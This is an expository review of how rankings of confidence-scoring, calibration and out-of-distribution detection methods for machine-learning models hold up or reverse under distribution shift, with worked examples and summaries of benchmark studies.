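# How stable are rankings of uncertainty and failure-detection methods across distributions?

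## What do rankings of confidence scores compare, and what decision do they serve?

A confidence score is a number attached to a machine-learning model's output, and a higher number means the output deserves more trust. For example, a classifier might label two photographs of moles benign, with a score of 0.97 for one and 0.61 for the other. Papers call the rule that computes the score a confidence scoring function or, with the sign reversed, an uncertainty measure. Researchers have proposed dozens of these rules, and a paper that introduces one usually includes a table in which the new rule outperforms older ones on a few datasets.

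People who build systems read such tables as advice and put the top method into their product. The advice is good only if the methods keep the same order on other data, with another model, for another task or under another metric. Builders also have to choose a method in advance. A clinic that installs the mole classifier must settle on one score before the first patient arrives, without knowing whether in the next year it will change cameras, see older patients or encounter a skin disease that was absent from the training photographs.

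### The gate

Confidence scores are used in a gate, a rule that accepts the output for input x if its score g(x) is at least a threshold τ, and otherwise withholds it or escalates it to a person or a stronger model. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) traces the idea to a 1957 paper by C.-K. Chow on machine reading of characters. A gate's coverage is the share of outputs it accepts.

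Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, 100 of which are wrong, and the operator has staff to review 200. The operator sets the threshold to accept the 800 outputs with the highest confidence scores, so coverage is 80%. Among the 200 outputs they review, the staff find 60 errors and 140 correct outputs. The other 40 errors are silent failures, which are wrong outputs accepted without review.

The 40 accepted errors are 5% of the 800 accepted outputs, a rate called the selective risk, and 4% of all 1,000 outputs. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) argue in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that both rates are legitimate and suit different people. A patient whose result has already been accepted wants the 5%, because it is the chance that an accepted result is wrong. Someone judging the whole system before any result has been accepted or rejected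 wants the 4%.

With the same 200 reviews, picking outputs at random would catch about 20 errors and leave 80 among the 800 accepted outputs. That is a selective risk of 10%, the same as the error rate with no gate. A perfect score would send all 100 errors to review. If the staff could review only 50 outputs, though, even a perfect score would let 50 errors through, or 5.3% of the 950 accepted. Rabanser and Papernot measure how far a score falls short of a perfect one at each coverage. In the example with 200 reviews, the gap is 5 percentage points.

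If a second score catches 70 errors in its 200 reviews, it leaves 30 silent failures and a selective risk of 3.75%, so it ranks above the score that caught 60. "Ranking" therefore has two meanings in this field. A confidence score ranks outputs from most to least trusted, and a benchmark ranks confidence scores by how well they do that.

The comparison is cleanest when both scores are computed from the same fixed model. Often they are not, because some methods require a change in how the model is trained, and the changed model makes different mistakes. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) points out that such a method can add errors that are easy to detect and then be credited for detecting them.

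A ranking of confidence scores also rests on an assumption about how the operator will use them, because the results depend on the review rule as well as the score. Maganti (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, studied a gate that works on single pixels, for a model that traces blood vessels in photographs of the retina. The best pairing of score and review rule cut the error rate on accepted pixels by about 80% while sending 25% of pixels to review. (The gate in the example above cuts its error rate by 50%, from 10% to 5%.) The worst pairing achieved less than a third of that reduction on the same images with the same model.

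### Where the scores come from

The scores that require the least computation are calculated directly from the model's output. A classifier's last layer produces one raw number per class, the logit, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. The maximum softmax probability (MSP), the probability of the top class, is the standard simple baseline. Entropy, −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ, depends on all the probabilities and is low when one class dominates, so its negative serves as a confidence score. The maximum logit is taken before softmax because softmax discards the logits' overall size, which may carry information about how familiar the input is. For example, logits of 10, 8 and 8 yield the same top probability, 0.79, as logits of 3, 1 and 1. The energy score, usually defined as log Σₖ exp(zₖ) over the logits zₖ, is a smoothed version of the maximum logit.

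Feature-based scores ignore the final probabilities and look one step earlier, at the vector of internal features that the network computes for an input. The Mahalanobis score, which *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) credits to Lee and colleagues, is the negative of the distance from that vector to the nearest class mean:

−minₖ (h − μₖ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h − μₖ)

Here h is the feature vector, μₖ is the mean of class k in the training data, and S is the covariance of the features, which keeps directions with high variance from dominating. Nearest-neighbor scores use the distance to the closest training examples instead of class means. Both kinds of score can be high for an input that closely resembles the training data but lies on the border between two classes, where the model is likely to err.

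Sampling-based scores require more than one prediction per input. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on after training, so repeated passes over one input give slightly different predictions; Maganti used 30 passes. A deep ensemble trains several networks from different random starting points. With either method, the score can be the MSP or entropy of the average prediction, or a measure of how much the predictions disagree. The usual measure of disagreement is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. If every pass returns 50–50, the entropy is at its maximum and the disagreement is zero. Researchers often interpret the disagreement as "epistemic" uncertainty, the kind that more training data would reduce, and the average entropy as "aleatoric" uncertainty, the kind inherent in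 the data.

Another option is to train a component to produce the confidence score. ConfidNet, one of the methods Jaeger and colleagues tested, adds a small head to a trained classifier and trains the head to predict the probability that the classifier gave to the true class.

Confidence scores need some adaptation for language models, because a free-text answer is not one of a fixed list of classes. Token probability is the product of the probabilities of the words or word fragments in the answer, or the average of their logarithms, which keeps long answers from scoring lower just because they are long. Agreement between samples is how often the model's answers match in meaning when it is asked the same question several times. Stated confidence is a percentage that the model writes when asked for one.

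### Calibration is not ranking

People want a confidence score to do at least three things, each studied in a separate literature: match the probability that an output is right, flag inputs unlike the training data, and rank right outputs above wrong ones. Only the ranking is directly necessary for a gate that decides which outputs to accept.

Honesty as a probability goes by the name of calibration. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define it so that among outputs with confidence p a share p is correct, for every p. Of a hundred predictions with confidence 0.8, eighty should be right. To measure departures from this they sort n predictions into bins by confidence and compute the expected calibration error:

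ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) · |acc(m) − conf(m)|

where nₘ is the number of predictions in bin m, acc(m) the share of them that are right and conf(m) their average confidence. The Brier score is the average squared distance between the predicted probabilities and what happened,

Brier = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₖ (pᵢₖ − yᵢₖ)²

with yᵢₖ equal to 1 if example i belongs to class k and 0 otherwise. Lower is better for both.

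Putting right outputs above wrong ones is what the failure AUROC measures. It is the probability that a random correct output has a higher confidence score than a random wrong one, with ties counting half:

failure AUROC = P(g(right) > g(wrong)) + ½ P(g(right) = g(wrong))

A coin toss gets 0.5 and a perfect ordering gets 1.

The worked example shows how much these can differ. In it, 760 of the 800 accepted outputs were right (95%), as were 140 of the 200 under review (70%). The first of three hypothetical scores assigns 0.90 to all 1,000 outputs. The second assigns 0.95 to the accepted group and 0.70 to the reviewed group. The third splits the outputs the same way but is overconfident, assigning 0.99 and 0.90. For simplicity, the Brier column uses only the confidence and whether the output was right.

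| Confidence attached | ECE | Brier score | Failure AUROC | Silent failures after 200 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 for all | 0 | 0.090 | 0.50 | 80, with ties broken at random |
| 0.95 or 0.70 | 0 | 0.080 | 0.72 | 40 |
| 0.99 or 0.90 | 0.072 | 0.089 | 0.72 | 40 |

The constant score is useless to a gate even though it is perfectly calibrated. A gate works exactly as well with the boastful score as with the honest one, despite the boastful score's poor calibration. The Brier score combines calibration and usefulness to a gate, and here it is barely better for the boastful score than for the constant one.

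The calibrated score and the overconfident one differ by a strictly increasing transformation φ, which changes the numbers but not their order. Since g(x) ≥ τ holds exactly when φ(g(x)) ≥ φ(τ), a gate that uses the transformed score and threshold accepts the same outputs as before. Such a transformation can therefore change calibration without changing which failures are silent. The operator can also set the threshold without calibrated numbers, by finding the value that sends, say, 20% of held-out cases to review. Calibration matters when someone reads the score as a probability, for instance to decide whether a 10% chance of error justifies a second opinion.

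A transformation that is not strictly increasing can give two different scores the same value, even if it never reverses their order. The gate then has to choose among tied outputs at random. Histogram binning, a calibration method that replaces every confidence in an interval with one value, ties all the outputs in that interval, and Rabanser and Papernot advise against it for this reason. Rounding can also create ties. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, Jaeger and colleagues found that ordinary 32-bit arithmetic caused rounding errors in the top probability for 82% of test images with one accurate network, because values very close to 1 became exactly 1. The failure AUROC of the MSP was 0.86 with 32-bit arithmetic and 0.95 with 64-bit arithmetic.

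Temperature scaling, the most common repair for calibration, can change the order of confidence scores when there are three classes, but not when there are two. It divides all logits by a constant T before softmax. With two classes, the top probability is 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/T)), where Δ is the gap between the logits. A larger gap gives a higher score at every T, so the order stays the same. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) gives a three-class example in which two inputs score 0.576 and 0.512 at T = 1, but 0.411 and 0.428 at T = 3, which reverses their order. Logits of 0, −1, −1 for the first input and 0, −0.1, −3 for the second produce these scores. The first input has two classes moderately behind its top class, while the second has only one close behind, and a higher temperature raises the probability of weak classes more than that of strong ones.

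In practice, temperature scaling seems to have little effect on the ordering. Rabanser and Papernot tried it with three networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes. It lowered the calibration error each time but left the distance from a perfect ordering largely unchanged, whereas ensembles of five networks improved the ordering most. Maganti also found no gain for the gate in a two-class problem.

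### Spotting unfamiliar inputs is not ranking either

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means flagging inputs that come from a different distribution than the training data, whether or not the model errs on them. Its main metric has the same form as the failure AUROC with different groups in it. The OOD AUROC is the probability that a random familiar input has a higher confidence score than a random OOD input:

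OOD AUROC = P(g(familiar) > g(OOD)) + ½ P(g(familiar) = g(OOD))

Papers often add the false positive rate at 95% true positives, or FPR95. One sets the threshold so that 95% of familiar inputs pass and reports the share of OOD inputs that pass as well. With familiar inputs as the positive class, as in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022), this is

FPR95 = FP / (FP + TN), at the threshold where TP / (TP + FN) = 0.95

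with TP and FN the familiar inputs that pass and fail, and FP and TN the OOD inputs that pass and fail. Conventions vary. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a set of medical benchmarks, treats the OOD inputs as the positive class, so a reader has to check which group a paper means before comparing its rates with another's.

A score can be good at catching errors and poor at spotting OOD records, or the reverse. *Towards Clear Expectations for Uncertainty Estimation* (Bouvier, Maggio and colleagues, 2022) computed several scores from the same deep ensemble on seven tabular datasets. For catching errors, total uncertainty (the entropy of the averaged prediction) reached an AUROC of 0.798, and its epistemic part reached 0.748. For spotting OOD records, the epistemic part did better, with 0.579 against 0.506 for total uncertainty. The distance to the ten nearest training records with the same label did better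 than either, at 0.639. The ensemble's OOD figures are weak, and the OOD records were unusual, such as women in an income dataset whose training part contained only men. Even so, an operator who chose between these two ensemble scores by their OOD results would have chosen the worse one for catching errors.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that part of the problem is that many of these scores measure whether an input produces unusual features or an unconfident prediction, rather than whether it comes from another distribution. An input from another distribution can produce ordinary features, and an ordinary input can be hard to classify. Jaeger and colleagues argue that if a score is meant to prevent a classifier's mistakes, it should be tested on how well it detects those mistakes.

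### Kinds of shift

How much the two jobs differ depends on what has changed in the data. Jaeger and colleagues illustrate the possibilities with a classifier that tells apes from bears. It will make some errors even on photographs like those it was trained on. Under covariate shift, the inputs change but "ape" and "bear" are still the right labels to choose from. The pictures may be blurred or noisy, come from a different source (as when a hospital replaces its scanner), or show breeds of ape that were absent from training. Jaeger and colleagues call the last two cases sub-class shift.

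New-class shift occurs when inputs belong to classes the model never saw in training. A meerkat is a near case because it resembles the training classes, and a photograph of a house number is a far one. *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025), a survey, separates near from far by similarity in meaning to the training data. For the photograph collection ImageNet, it counts pictures of textures and handwritten digits as far. The distinction matters when choosing a score, since *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that distance-based scores detect far inputs easily but do worse on near ones. Jaeger and colleagues object to the word "near" because a blurred image of a training class, such as an ape, is nearer to the training data than any meerkat, yet the usual OOD benchmarks leave such images out.

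Under new-class shift, the correct label is not among the classifier's options. Every prediction on a meerkat is wrong, so flagging the input also catches the error. The classifier still makes ordinary mistakes on apes and bears, but OOD detection gives no credit for catching those. Under covariate shift, the classifier can still be right about a shifted input, so detecting the shift is not the same as detecting errors. A score that is low for every blurred photograph detects blur well, but when used as a gate it fills the reviewers' queue with blurred apes that the classifier had recognized.

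### When the order changes

A ranking reversal occurs when method A beats method B under one condition and loses to it under another. To summarize how well two whole rankings agree, many studies use Kendall's tau. One goes through all pairs of methods and counts the pairs that stand in the same order in both rankings (concordant) and those that have swapped (discordant). For n methods without ties,

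τ = (concordant − discordant) / (n(n − 1)/2)

The result is 1 for identical orders and −1 for exactly opposite ones. Four methods make six pairs. The table gives invented selective risks, in percent at 80% coverage, for four scores on familiar data and under four kinds of shift. The bottom row shows the regret of an operator who chose A because it had the lowest risk on familiar data. Regret is how much higher A's risk is than that of the best score under the same condition.

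| Score | Familiar | Blur | New hospital | New camera | New classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 8.0 | 9.0 | 8.0 | 9.0 |
| B | 2.5 | 9.0 | 8.0 | 9.0 | 10.0 |
| C | 3.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| D | 3.5 | 11.0 | 11.0 | 10.0 | 7.0 |
| Tau against familiar | – | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Regret of choosing A | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 2.0 |

Blur quadruples A's selective risk and worsens the others too, but the order stays the same, so A was still the right choice. At the new hospital, A and B swap places, so five pairs agree, one disagrees, and tau is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. With the new camera, tau is again 0.67, but the swap is between C and D, which the operator was not going to use. Tau gives a swap the same weight whether it is at the top or bottom of the ranking, and whether the gap is small or large. With new classes, D moves from last to first while A, B and C keep their order, so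 three pairs agree, three disagree, and tau is zero. A low tau is therefore a reason to look at the table behind it, and a fairly high one does not guarantee that the top-ranked score is unchanged.

The blur column is worth keeping apart from the others because rankings can stay the same even when every method gets worse. Papers on distribution shift often report that all methods deteriorate, which readers can easily mistake for evidence that rankings are unstable. The operator needs a different score if the order changes, but if the methods keep their order as they deteriorate, the score chosen on the benchmark is still the right one and the operator needs a better model, a larger review team or lower coverage.

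Both patterns occur in the results of Jaeger and colleagues, who averaged selective risk over all coverages (AURC, where lower is better). One test used BREEDS, a collection of photographs built to study unseen sub-classes. For a transformer network, moving from familiar to unseen sub-classes raised the averaged risk from 0.19% to 10.5% for the MSP, from 0.35% to 12.0% for the maximum logit and from 0.47% to 15.9% for the Mahalanobis score. All three collapsed but kept their order. With the same type of network trained on photographs of house numbers, the MSP led the Mahalanobis score on familiar images, 0.40% to 0.52%. Adding images of everyday objects from CIFAR-10 to the test, a far new-class shift, reversed that order, with the MSP at 5.27% and the Mahalanobis score at 4.88%.

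The averaged risk rose in that last test partly because the added images made up 29% of the test set and the classifier could not get any of them right. That would have raised the risk whichever score was used. Comparisons between columns of such a table mix the quality of a score with the difficulty of the data, so only comparisons within a column help in choosing between scores. In the column with the added objects, an operator who had picked the MSP because it led on familiar images would have had a regret of 0.39 percentage points.

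## Do the methods with the best calibration stay best when the data shift?

Temperature scaling adds one number to a trained network, and on familiar data it calibrates about as well as methods that need several times the computing. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested whether this holds when the data shift. They compared temperature scaling with the plain MSP, Monte Carlo dropout, ensembles of ten networks and stochastic variational inference (SVI), which learns a probability distribution for every weight in a network instead of a single value. They also tested versions of dropout and SVI that need less computing because they act only on the last layer.

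The data included handwritten digits (MNIST), photographs (CIFAR-10 and ImageNet), newsgroup posts and 37 million records from online advertising. Ovadia and colleagues shifted the photographs by applying 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise, at five intensities each, which gave 80 versions of each test set. They shifted the advertising records by replacing more and more of the entries with random ones.

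Under light corruption, the methods had similarly low calibration errors on the photographs. All of them got worse as the intensity rose, but temperature scaling got worse much faster than the ensembles. Ovadia and colleagues plot the errors at each intensity and give exact numbers as quartiles over all the shifted test sets. The table shows these quartiles for ECE.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Ad clicks |
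|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.057 / 0.127 / 0.288 | 0.057 / 0.102 / 0.164 | 0.041 / 0.097 / 0.135 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.022 / 0.049 / 0.180 | 0.031 / 0.072 / 0.129 | 0.055 / 0.113 / 0.149 |
| Dropout | 0.021 / 0.034 / 0.174 | 0.017 / 0.043 / 0.109 | 0.043 / 0.085 / 0.116 |
| Ensemble | 0.031 / 0.037 / 0.110 | 0.022 / 0.032 / 0.053 | 0.044 / 0.100 / 0.141 |

The quartiles are computed separately for each method, so they do not compare methods on identical corruptions, but the lower quartiles come mostly from mild corruptions and the upper ones from severe corruptions. On CIFAR-10, temperature scaling does better than the ensemble at the 25th percentile but clearly worse at the 75th, so their ranking reverses. On the advertising data, temperature scaling is worse than no correction at every quartile.

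### Why one temperature stops fitting

Suppose a two-class classifier gives every familiar image a gap of 4 between its logits and is right 90% of the time. Its raw confidence is 1/(1 + exp(−4)), or 98%. Fitting the temperature T on these images means solving 1/(1 + exp(−4/T)) = 0.9, which gives T = 1.82. Blurring the images then narrows the gap, but accuracy falls faster than confidence.

| | Familiar | Mild blur | Heavy blur |
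|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between logits | 4 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 70% | 60% |
| Confidence without scaling | 98% | 95% | 92% |
| Confidence at T = 1.82 | 90% | 84% | 80% |
| Temperature that would fit | 1.82 | 3.54 | 6.17 |

The old temperature still helps in this example, cutting the excess confidence under mild blur from 25 points to 14. But each level of blur needs a different temperature. At T = 3.54, the classifier's confidence would be 76% on familiar images, where it is right 90% of the time.

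Real images have many different gaps, so the usual procedure picks the T that maximizes the likelihood of the correct labels in a held-out set. For two classes, setting the derivative to zero gives

Σᵢ Δᵢ (rᵢ − pᵢ) = 0

where Δᵢ is the gap for image i, pᵢ its confidence after scaling, and rᵢ is 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. The fitted T therefore makes confidence match accuracy on average, with more weight on images with large gaps. Accuracy enters the equation only through the familiar images. On shifted images, confidence stays right only if the gaps happen to shrink at the same rate as accuracy falls.

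Temperature scaling can also worsen calibration on shifted data. If a network is underconfident on familiar data, the fitted temperature is below 1 and raises confidence on all inputs, including shifted inputs on which the network was already overconfident.

An ensemble adjusts its confidence separately for each input. Five networks might all give "ape" 90% on a clear photograph, so their average is 90%. On a blurred copy, three might still give "ape" 90% while the other two give "bear" 90% and "ape" 10%. The average for "ape" is then (3 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.1)/5, or 58%. An ensemble's top probability can never exceed the average of its members' top probabilities. Averaging therefore helps calibration if the members are overconfident and disagree more on shifted inputs. It does nothing if they all make the same mistake, and it hurts calibration if they were already underconfident.

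### Do ensembles stay on top?

Ovadia and colleagues concluded that ensembles did best on most metrics and that methods ranked in mostly the same order across datasets. Single networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated under medium or strong shift, so size alone did not explain the ensembles' advantage. Ensembles of five networks gave most of the benefit of ensembles of ten.

There were exceptions. On MNIST, SVI had the lowest accuracy on unaltered digits but by far the best Brier score on strongly rotated or displaced ones. On the advertising data, dropout had a lower median calibration error than the ensemble, and at randomization rates above 60% it also had a better Brier score.

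All of those image shifts were artificial. *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (Seligmann, Becker and colleagues, 2023) used WILDS, a collection of datasets whose shifts arose in practice. Three of the tasks were recognizing animals photographed by cameras in new places, land use in satellite images from other years, and treatments applied to cells in new laboratory batches. On these tasks, ensembles of convolutional networks were much more accurate and much better calibrated than single networks.

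Ensembles lost their advantage on two text tasks, spotting toxic comments and predicting the star ratings given by reviewers who were absent from the training data. For both, Seligmann and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small pretrained transformer. The ensembles were no more accurate than their members and almost never better calibrated. They suspect that the members ended up nearly the same because they all started from the same pretrained weights. That can't be the whole explanation, because the image ensembles also shared pretrained weights, except in the last layer, and still worked. The failure may also be specific to DistilBERT, the only text model they tried.

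They also measured whether the models were overconfident or underconfident, and the results were consistent with averaging making predictions less confident. Ensembles were almost always less overconfident than single networks, but they tended to become underconfident where the single networks were already well calibrated. A method can therefore rank well as a single network but poorly as an ensemble. In predicting wealth from satellite images, a variational method called Bayes By Backprop was among the best-calibrated single methods, but an ensemble of these networks was the worst-calibrated ensemble.

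Results on medical signals partly support this. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification on Biosignal Classification Tasks under Dataset Shift* (Xia, Han and Mascolo, 2022) added noise, gaps and distortion to recordings of coughs, breathing and speech used to test for COVID-19. The ensemble did relatively best on accuracy and uncertainty, while temperature scaling did not keep its calibration error low. However, a Bayesian network had the steadiest calibration error, though its accuracy was the lowest of the five methods.

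### Prediction intervals under real shifts

A regression model predicts a number, such as the volume of a heart chamber, and can express its confidence as an interval around that number. If the model is calibrated, its 90% intervals contain the true value 90% of the time. This share is called interval coverage and is unrelated to a gate's coverage. *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?* (Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön, 2023) compared five ways of making such intervals.

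Gustafsson and colleagues adjusted five methods until coverage, the share of true values that fall inside the predicted intervals, was exactly 90% on familiar held-out images. Conformal prediction takes the 90th percentile of the errors on held-out data and adds it to and subtracts it from every new prediction. A Gaussian network outputs a mean and a variance, and quantile regression outputs the two ends of the interval directly. The other two methods are an ensemble of five plain networks and an ensemble of five Gaussian networks. On two synthetic datasets without a shift, coverage stayed between 90% and 91%. The table shows coverage on six real datasets, in percent.

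| Task and shift | Conformal | Plain ensemble | Gaussian | Gaussian ensemble | Quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth, other African countries | 87.1 | 87.3 | 84.5 | 86.6 | 82.4 |
| Heart volume, contracted to filled | 60.3 | 70.7 | 73.1 | 79.6 | 71.1 |
| Brain tumors, other scans | 88.6 | 87.8 | 87.4 | 86.8 | 87.9 |
| Skin lesions, Austria to Australia | 70.8 | 74.2 | 79.7 | 82.3 | 72.0 |
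| Cell nuclei, other hospitals | 84.1 | 81.3 | 58.9 | 54.9 | 68.4 |
| Buildings, US cities to rural Austria | 63.8 | 77.2 | 69.9 | 81.2 | 76.3 |

No method reached 90% on any of them. Conformal prediction mathematically guarantees at least 90%, but only if new data are exchangeable with the held-out data, meaning that their order carries no information. It fails much as temperature scaling does, because its margin is based on errors on familiar images and stays the same when the errors grow.

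The Gaussian ensemble is best in three rows but last on cell nuclei, where its regret relative to conformal prediction is 29 percentage points. Gustafsson and colleagues could not explain that result. The plain ensemble leads in only one row but has the smallest average shortfall from 90%, at 10.2 points, followed by the Gaussian ensemble at 11.4. The other three methods fall short by 13.6 to 14.4 points. These averages favor ensembles for someone who can't predict the shift, though six datasets is a small sample.

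Interval length also matters, because a method could reach 90% coverage with intervals too wide to be useful. Plain ensembles gave shorter intervals than conformal prediction on every dataset. Neither quantile regression nor the Gaussian network gave consistently shorter intervals than the other. On held-out skin images, the quantile intervals averaged 406 pixels and the Gaussian ones 535, but on a synthetic task of judging the angle of a chair, the quantile intervals were more than twice as long as the Gaussian ones.

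### Sixteen encoders under cloud, noise and blur

The most detailed recent evidence concerns models for satellite and aerial images. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, August 2026) tested 16 encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a vector of features. Eight had been trained on satellite or aerial images and seven on ordinary photographs, and one was a baseline with random filters. Lehmann and colleagues kept the encoders fixed and trained a small linear classifier on each one's features. They also checked 152 papers on geospatial foundation models and found that none reported a calibration metric, so people choosing among these models have to rely mostly on accuracy.

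The shifts were simulated sensor noise, motion blur, and cloud with shadows, each at five severities. The table shows the calibration error under cloud, averaged over four classification datasets.

| Encoder | Clean | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 (photographs) | 0.020 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Swin-Tiny (photographs) | 0.064 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.32 |
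| Panopticon (satellite) | 0.023 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Clay V1.5 (satellite) | 0.025 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Mean of 7 photograph encoders | 0.038 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| Mean of 8 satellite encoders | 0.034 | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.56 |

ViT-L/16 has the best calibration of the 16 encoders on clean images and Swin-Tiny has the worst, but Swin-Tiny is the best under cloud from severity 2 onward. At cloud severity 3, ViT-L/16's calibration error is 0.12 higher than Swin-Tiny's. Under motion blur of the same severity, ViT-L/16 is still the best, with an error of 0.04, and Swin-Tiny ranks in the middle with 0.09. Sensor noise increases calibration error more than cloud or blur does, and seven encoders are above 0.6 by severity 3.

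The satellite encoders are as well calibrated as the others before the data shift, but they are more overconfident under every shift at every severity. Their features seem to move less when the image deteriorates, which gives the classifier on top little basis for lowering its confidence. Averaged over the shifts, 14% of their predictions were wrong, more than 90% confident and based on features that had moved further than the median, compared with 6% for the photograph encoders. This is only a correlation, and the two groups also differ in architecture and size. Panopticon does not fit the explanation well because its features also hardly move, yet it was the least overconfident encoder by this measure.

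Lehmann and colleagues then tried three remedies, including temperature scaling fitted on 400 clean images per dataset. Scaling lowered the calibration error at cloud severity 3 for only 6 of the 16 encoders. For Swin-Tiny, scaling raised the error by 0.069 at severity 3 and by 0.083 at severity 5, enough to drop the model from first place to about sixth among the scaled encoders. A fitted temperature below 1 would explain these increases.

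Ensembles of five linear classifiers had a lower calibration error than temperature scaling for 8 of 15 encoders at cloud severity 1, 12 at severity 3 and 11 at severity 5. This lead is consistent with the 2019 result, but the benefit was small. At severity 3, the ensembles lowered the average error only from about 0.33 to 0.30, and at severity 5 they left six encoders with worse calibration than no correction did. This is a weak test of ensembles in general, because all five classifiers were given the same features and could differ only in how they used them.

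The third remedy replaced the linear classifier with a Gaussian process, which models a distribution over possible functions. This method did best under severe cloud, where it roughly halved the calibration error at similar accuracy. But its calibration error on clean images was 0.108, against 0.036 for the linear classifier, so anyone comparing the methods only on clean images would have rejected it.

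### The gain from abstaining

A gate depends on the order of the confidence scores rather than their calibration, so Lehmann and colleagues also measured how much accuracy rises when a gate withholds the least confident 10% of outputs. The gain shrank toward zero as severity increased. It fell slightly below zero for the random baseline under cloud, and for three satellite encoders (OLMo-Base, TerraMind and DOFA-Base) under sensor noise. In those cases, withholding outputs at random would have given slightly higher accuracy.

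Part of this decline follows from the drop in accuracy itself. If accuracy is a, withholding 10% of outputs can raise it to at most a/0.9, a gain of a/9, even with a perfect score. Mean accuracy fell from 84% on clean images to 34% at cloud severity 3 and 15% at severity 5, so the largest possible gain fell from 9.3 points to 3.8 and then 1.7. At such low accuracies, a gate that reviews 10% of outputs can improve accuracy only slightly, whichever score it uses. This limit does not explain the negative gains, but those may be little more than noise when accuracy is close to chance.

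Lehmann and colleagues suggest using a model's features, instead of its confidence, to decide when to abstain. This may not always help much. In the regression experiments, Gustafsson and colleagues withheld predictions for images with unusual features. On a synthetic cell-counting task, this raised interval coverage from 54% to 89% but rejected almost half the images. On the heart images, it rejected 29% and raised coverage only from 73% to 75%.

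### What changes places and what only gets worse

Lehmann and colleagues used Kendall's tau to measure how much the order of 16 encoders changed between clean images and cloud severity 3. For calibration error, tau was 0.07, so about 64 of the 120 pairs of encoders kept their order and 56 swapped. For accuracy, tau was 0.39, so about 83 pairs kept their order and 37 swapped. Some of the calibration swaps mean little, because the clean errors all lie between 0.020 and 0.064, but the swap between Swin-Tiny and ViT-L/16 is large.

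From cloud severity 3 to severity 5, calibration got worse for every encoder, but their ranking mostly held, with a tau of 0.72 and about 103 pairs in the same order. The reordering happened earlier, between clean and moderately damaged images, as it did for temperature scaling and ensembles on CIFAR-10. On photographs, however, ensembles stayed better calibrated than single convolutional networks under both artificial and natural shifts.

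A builder can therefore learn more from a moderately damaged test set than from a clean one, if the damage is of the right kind. Swin-Tiny is the encoder with the lowest calibration error at cloud severity 3, and it is still the best at severity 5. Under motion blur of severity 3, however, choosing Swin-Tiny would have a regret of 0.05, while choosing ViT-L/16, the best encoder on clean images, would have none.

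## Does the best out-of-distribution detector on one pair of datasets win on another?

Researchers usually test an OOD detector on pairs of datasets. They train the classifier on one dataset, which counts as familiar, and take the OOD inputs from the other. They choose the pairs themselves, and by 2021 several well-known detectors had each outperformed their predecessors on the pairs in their own papers. *No True State-of-the-Art?* (Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) tested three of these detectors on the same 16 pairs.

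They trained one architecture, ResNet-34, separately on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. The OOD images came from those three datasets and four others (CelebA, STL-10, TinyImageNet and LSUN). Of the 21 combinations, they dropped three that paired a dataset with itself and two with overlapping classes, leaving 16.

Tajwar and colleagues compared the MSP, the Mahalanobis score and ODIN. ODIN applies temperature scaling with a high temperature and can also alter the input slightly to raise the top probability. It normally needs tuning on OOD images. For the main comparison, they assumed that no such images were available in advance, so they fixed the temperature at 1,000 and did not alter the input. They also tested their own method, pairwise OOD detection (POD), which averages the squared distances from an input to 20 training images of each class and keeps the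 smallest average.

| Comparison by OOD AUROC | Wins out of 16, all training data | Wins out of 16, a tenth of the data |
|---|---|---|
| ODIN over MSP | 14 | 13 |
| Mahalanobis over MSP | 14 | 7 |
| Mahalanobis over ODIN | 12 | 3 |
| POD over MSP | 13 | 13 |
| POD over ODIN | 12 | 3 |
| POD over Mahalanobis | 4 | 10 |

No method beats another on all 16 pairs, but many of the wins are small. With all the training data, Mahalanobis and ODIN are less than one point apart on nine pairs, including all six with SVHN as the training set. Some reversals are larger. Mahalanobis leads ODIN by 8.4 points when CIFAR-10 is the training set and CelebA is OOD, but trails it by 3.2 when CIFAR-100 is the training set and CIFAR-10 is OOD.

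With a tenth of the data, ODIN wins 13 pairs and Mahalanobis wins three, but their average AUROCs are almost the same, at 77.8% and 77.6%. Two of Mahalanobis's wins are by about 30 points or more, both with SVHN as the OOD set. An operator who mainly wants to avoid very poor detection on any one pair might well choose Mahalanobis, even though ODIN wins more often.

Tajwar and colleagues attribute Mahalanobis's decline to the covariance matrix, which takes many examples to estimate. The results for POD fit this explanation, since POD needs no covariance matrix and overtakes Mahalanobis when data are scarce. The networks also got much worse, with accuracy on CIFAR-100 falling from 79% to 37%, so worse features may explain part of the decline.

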